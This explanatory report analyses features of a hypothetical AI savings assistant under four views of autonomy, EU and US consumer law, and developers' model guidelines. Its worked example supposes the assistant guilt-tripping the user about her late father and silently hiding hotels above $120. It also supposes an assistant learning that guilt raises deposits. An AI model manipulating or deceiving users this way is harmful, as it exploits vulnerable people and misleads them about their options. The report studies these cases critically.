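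Persistence after a refusal can also protect people. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) reports 2,550 test conversations in which users disclosed suicidal thoughts and turned down a referral to outside help. Giving up after the first refusal could be dangerous in these cases. The 17 chatbots differed widely in how often they recommended help again after a refusal, and leading models were at both ends of the range. A referral, unlike a companion's plea, directs the user to people outside the app. The researchers therefore also recorded how often a chatbot presented itself as the user's source of support.

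In less urgent cases, the assistant should find out what a refusal means before it repeats itself. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an older person who misses a dose of medicine. She may have forgotten it, be confused, be suffering side effects or have decided not to take it. Another reminder might be enough if she forgot, but if she has made a decision, the assistant ignores what she wants by reminding her again.

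The fourth test could change which assistant a company releases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users approve of one version's advice immediately, but only 700 still approve a month later. With another version, 800 approve at first and 760 a month later. A company that looks only at immediate ratings will release the first version, although more users approve of the second after a month.

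## How the four views and current rules judge particular features of an assistant

Suppose Ruth has paid off her credit card and wants to buy a flat. She earns $4,000 a month and needs a deposit of $24,000. She types "Help me save for a flat" and lets her assistant move money between her accounts. The company behind it charges a flat fee of $5 a month, answers complaints, and can't change her settings without her agreement. The assistant has eight features:

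1. It moves 5 percent of her pay, or $200, into savings each payday. It tells her this and explains the figure, and she can change or stop the transfer with one tap.
2. It raises the rate by one percentage point of pay each year unless she objects. It mentions this once, on the first day.
3. It offers to ask her every Sunday how the saving is going, and she accepts.
4. Ruth decides to pay $50 to charity for any month in which her savings don't grow by $200.
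5. The penalty is the same, but the company keeps the money.
6. The assistant adds a 24-hour wait before she can spend her savings. It tells her about the wait, which she can remove at a day's notice.
7. When she is about to spend $300 on a weekend away, which she can afford, it says her late father would have been disappointed in her.
8. When she asks for hotels, it leaves out every room above $120 a night and doesn't tell her.

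At $200 a month, Ruth will need ten years to save the deposit. If her pay stays the same, the yearly increases shorten this to about six and a half years.

Each view applies its own test:

- For a libertarian paternalist, the feature must steer Ruth towards what she would judge best for herself, and she must be able to refuse it easily.
- On the self-binding view, the feature must enforce a rule that Ruth wrote or knowingly adopted.
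- On the reasons view, it must work through Ruth's own reasoning.
- On the non-domination view, Ruth must control the feature, somebody must answer for it, and the company must not profit at her expense.

| Feature | Libertarian paternalism | Self-binding | Reasons | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preset 5% transfer | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly increase | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Weekly check-in | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
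| $50 penalty to charity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $50 penalty to the company | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 24-hour delay | Doubtful | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Guilt message | Doubtful | No | No | No |
| Hidden hotels | No | No | No | No |

### Why the verdicts differ

Only the self-binding view rejects the preset transfer, because Ruth asked for help with a goal but never made a rule about 5 percent. The other three views can accept the transfer because she wants to save, has read the explanation and can change the rate. If she hadn't read the explanation, the reasons view would object too, since she might be keeping the transfer out of inertia, as many employees do with their pension rates.

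The yearly increase has the same problem on the self-binding view and a further one on the reasons view. By the fourth year the assistant is moving 8 percent of Ruth's pay, and she may have forgotten hearing about the increases. A libertarian paternalist can still accept them because she can stop them with one tap. That seems lenient, since she can't refuse an increase she hasn't noticed.

If the company keeps the penalty, it earns ten times its monthly fee whenever Ruth has a bad month, so it has less reason to help her avoid one. That alone makes the arrangement unacceptable on the non-domination view. It is acceptable on the other views as long as Ruth knew where the money would go, because she chose the penalty and it gives her the same reason to save whoever receives it.

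The delay is harder to judge. Thaler and Sunstein were willing to make employees wait before leaving a pension plan, but Ruth can't easily refuse a day's wait if she has to pay a garage tonight. On the reasons view, the delay helps by giving her time to think, but it favours saving because it applies only to spending. On the self-binding view, it fails because she didn't ask for it. It is more acceptable on the non-domination view because she can end the arrangement at a day's notice, as could the man who gave his partner the key to his candy cabinet.

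Three of the views reject the guilt message: one because it enforces no rule that Ruth set, another because it makes her feel guilty about a trip she can afford, and the third because she has no setting to stop the assistant from mentioning her father. A libertarian paternalist might point out that she can still book the trip, though grief may make the message hard to resist.

All four views accept the check-in and the charity penalty, but this doesn't mean either will help her. Most of the Philippine savers who set their own penalties paid them.

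### Details that reverse a verdict

Who proposed a rule matters most on the self-binding view. If Ruth had asked for the 24-hour delay because she knows she books holidays late at night, the delay would be acceptable on that view. If the assistant had suggested the $50 penalty and she had tapped "OK", there would be much less reason to treat the penalty as hers, since defaults can influence what people commit to. Users of stickK, for example, signed longer contracts when the website preset a longer one.

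How an arrangement ends can matter just as much. Suppose Ruth agrees to the charity penalty for three months. If the contract then ends, it has enforced only rules she adopted. If it renews automatically, from the fourth month it enforces a rule she never adopted, so the renewal is unacceptable on the self-binding view. A libertarian paternalist might accept the renewal if Ruth could cancel easily.

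Hiding the hotels is acceptable on three of the views if the assistant discloses it. The assistant could write, "I've left out 14 hotels above $120. Do you want to see them?" Ruth could then refuse the filter, think about whether she agrees with it, and turn it off. On the self-binding view, she would still need to set the limit herself. A reminder with the new figures before each yearly increase would satisfy the reasons view. But telling Ruth that the company keeps her $50 doesn't change the verdict on the non-domination view, because the company still earns more when she fails.

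### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

If the company also sells the assistant in the European Union, it must comply with the EU's AI Act, which has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. The main provision, Article 5(1)(a), covers "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). The ban applies only if the technique also materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

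**Technique.** Ruth can read the remark about her father, so it isn't subliminal. It may still be purposefully manipulative, a category that the Commission's guidelines connect with exploiting biases and psychological vulnerabilities. Hiding the more expensive hotels could count as deceptive. A transfer that the assistant announces and explains would be hard to classify as any of these.

Lawyers disagree about how much the maker's intentions matter. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads the guidelines as banning a purposefully manipulative system only if the company that provides or uses it intends significant harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. The Act's wording supports the broader reading. It covers systems with the "objective, or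 the effect" of distorting behaviour, and its preamble states that intent to cause significant harm isn't necessary. This matters for Ruth because a company might reward its assistant only for increasing deposits, and the assistant might then learn by trial and error that guilt increases them.

**Distortion of behaviour.** The technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead her to make one she otherwise wouldn't have. Both of the assistant's worst features might qualify. Ruth might cancel a trip she had budgeted for, or book a room she dislikes because she thinks there's nothing better. The preset transfer also changes what she does, but it leaves her able to make an informed decision.

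The case against the assistant probably fails on **significant harm**, because missing a weekend away is only a disappointment and the money is still in Ruth's account. The answer could change if the messages pushed her to save her rent money, or if she gave up seeing friends for years, since the preamble includes harms that accumulate over time.

Because the ban covers only systems likely to cause significant harm, it can allow a beneficial method that even the most permissive of the four views rejects. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines' examples of systems unlikely to cause such harm include one that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Thaler and Sunstein, who hold the most permissive view, object to subliminal messages even when a government announces them.

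The guidelines don't bind courts, as the law firm Freshfields points out, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means. According to Paul, Weiss' summary, *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, a companion provision bans systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". Severe debt might fall within that wording, but bereavement probably doesn't. This provision requires significant harm too.

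### Deceptive design and consumer law in Europe

The Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries, bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. But as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, the ban applies only to online platforms and excludes practices already covered by EU consumer or data protection law. An assistant that talks to Ruth in private is probably not an online platform, because online platforms make their users' material available to the public, as social networks and marketplaces do.

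Older consumer law fits Ruth's case better. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 as a "general safety net", which covers misleading omissions and aggressive practices before, during and after a transaction. One sign of an aggressive practice is that a trader knowingly exploits a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement, and the death of Ruth's father might well qualify. The pressure must significantly impair her freedom of choice and affect a decision about a product, but it doesn't have to cause significant harm. Leaving $300 in a savings account that the company runs could count as such a decision.

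Since June 2026, another EU rule has banned traders from using deceptive or manipulative interfaces when they conclude financial services contracts at a distance. The rule might apply when Ruth opens the savings account through the assistant, but it is less likely to cover a remark about a hotel two years later.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a Digital Fairness Act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on a text before it becomes law. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

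Article 10 would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative design to every trader with an online interface. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the proposal lists ten manipulative designs that would always be unlawful. One is presenting refusal as the wrong choice. A button labelled "No, I'd rather let Dad down" would be a clear example. The assistant's actual message is a less clear example because it comes in a conversation.

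The proposal would also make it easier to treat Ruth as vulnerable. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the proposal's recognition that people can become vulnerable through personal circumstances as well as age or disability. They also note that it treats continuing to use a service as a decision the law protects. An assistant that made Ruth feel guilty about ending the Sunday check-ins might therefore be covered even if she spent no money.

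Article 26 covers software, including AI agents, that can make contracts for consumers. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that on first use a consumer would have to choose one of three settings. She could confirm every contract, confirm only some based on criteria she sets, such as a maximum price, or let the agent act alone. She could change her choice at any time. Ruth, for example, might have her hotel-booking assistant check with her before spending more than $120. This rule comes close to satisfying the self-binding view, because the company couldn't preset her choice.

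But Article 26 excludes financial services, so it might protect Ruth when her assistant books a $90 room but not when the assistant moves $200 of her pay into savings every month. On the self-binding view, this exclusion removes protection from the feature that affects her money most.

The article also covers conflicts of interest. If a hotel paid the company for recommending it, the assistant would have to tell Ruth and get her confirmation, even if she had chosen to let it act alone. Legal 500 compares this to a duty of loyalty. The rule partly addresses the non-domination view's concern about profit, but it applies to contracts that the agent proposes. The $50 penalty isn't a commission from a merchant, so the rule probably wouldn't cover it.

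Critics want the law to rely less on individual choices. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. For example, Ruth could choose full autonomy on the first day because she was in a hurry, and never open that menu again. A brief published by the DSA Observatory had called for a ban on design that sacrifices users' autonomy to a provider's commercial interests. That is close to the non-domination view, but every company has commercial interests, so a court would have to decide which ones are acceptable.

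### American consumer-protection law

The United States has no general federal ban on manipulation. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

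Hiding the hotels could be deceptive, especially if the assistant implied that it was showing every available room. The guilt message probably isn't deceptive, because it makes no false claim about a product. It would also be hard to call unfair when Ruth has lost no money.

For financial products, the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 goes further and bans "abusive" practices. These include taking unreasonable advantage of a customer's reasonable reliance on a company to act in her interests. This provision would fit well if Ruth's assistant hid higher-interest savings accounts to keep her in the company's own.

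In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined Hello Digit, which ran an automated savings app, $2.7 million for breaking promises to its customers. The company had promised that its automatic transfers into savings wouldn't overdraw customers' bank accounts, but some did. It had also kept interest that it had told customers it wouldn't keep. The Bureau did not object to automatic saving itself.

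American payment rules may apply to the yearly increase. They generally entitle a customer to ten days' written notice when the amount of a regular electronic withdrawal changes. The notice would remind Ruth of the increase, which is roughly what the reasons view requires. But a customer may agree to be notified only when the amount falls outside a certain range, and automatic transfers between her own accounts at one bank are generally exempt.

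Another federal law covers online sellers who treat a customer's silence as agreement to further charges. They must state the terms clearly, obtain her informed consent and give her a simple way to stop the charges. The law might cover a penalty contract that renews automatically. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle the Federal Trade Commission's case over Prime subscriptions. The Commission had also adopted a broader rule on cancelling subscriptions, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025.

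### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Ruth's assistant may run on another company's language model, and two leading developers publish rules for how their models should behave. They revise these rules, so the dates matter.

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells its model Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it must not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Anthropic considers it a warning sign if Claude is influencing somebody in a way that it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing or that the person would be upset to discover.

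This is close to the reasons view. Ruth's father did worry about money, so the remark about him may be accurate, but it is barely relevant to a trip she can afford. She would presumably also be upset to learn why the assistant mentioned him.

Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude customize it, but not use it to manipulate users against their own interests. The company behind Ruth's assistant shouldn't be able to defend itself by arguing that saving for a flat is in her interests, because the general rule against exploiting psychological weaknesses makes no exception for good causes. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. It accepts users relying on Claude if they would endorse that reliance on reflection. This resembles Sunstein's standard and has the same difficulty about whose later judgement counts.

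In the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI focuses more on whose purposes the model serves. The model must not steer users to serve its own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. It also must not treat raising OpenAI's revenue as a goal in itself. Leaving out the more expensive hotels looks like concealment, but the agenda might belong to the company that built Ruth's assistant rather than to the model. OpenAI's separate instruction not to mislead users seems to cover that case better.

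These rules are stricter than most of the law, since both prohibit manipulation even when it causes no significant harm. But they are harder for Ruth to enforce. She normally can't sue over a model's breach of its developer's guidelines, although American regulators can treat a company's false public promises as deceptive. The guidelines also mainly govern what the model does, while the company decides who receives the $50.

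### Features that no rule reaches

The clearest gap between the views and the rules concerns the penalty that the company keeps. It is wrong on the non-domination view, but Ruth chose the amount and knew who would receive it, so the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques doesn't apply and an American regulator would have no deception to punish. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce excessive penalties in contracts, but $50 is probably too little to qualify, and a court would give more weight to the size of the charge than to whether the company gains when its customers fail.

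The preset transfer is another feature that is legal but unacceptable under one of the four views. Payment law requires Ruth to authorize transfers from her bank account, but a broad permission given on the first day may be enough. A strict defender of the self-binding view would want her to approve the 5 percent itself. Legislators in several countries have taken the opposite approach to pensions and now require employers to preset contributions.

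The 24-hour delay is equally hard to challenge if the company discloses it. Banks have long offered accounts that require notice before a withdrawal, and the law treats the wait as an ordinary contract term. It generally makes no legal difference whether the customer wanted the wait as a restraint on herself or accepted it because it came with the account.

European consumer law may cover the guilt message, and both developers' rules discourage it, but if several companies had a part in the assistant, Ruth might not know which one is responsible for it. Jenkins and colleagues observe that the AI Act gives separate duties to providers, deployers, importers and distributors, and that these roles don't neatly fit an AI agent assembled from many parts. They want manipulation to count as a failure for which somebody is accountable, alongside security faults and botched tasks. That would help Ruth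 only if the companies agreed in advance which of them must investigate such a message and has the power to stop it.
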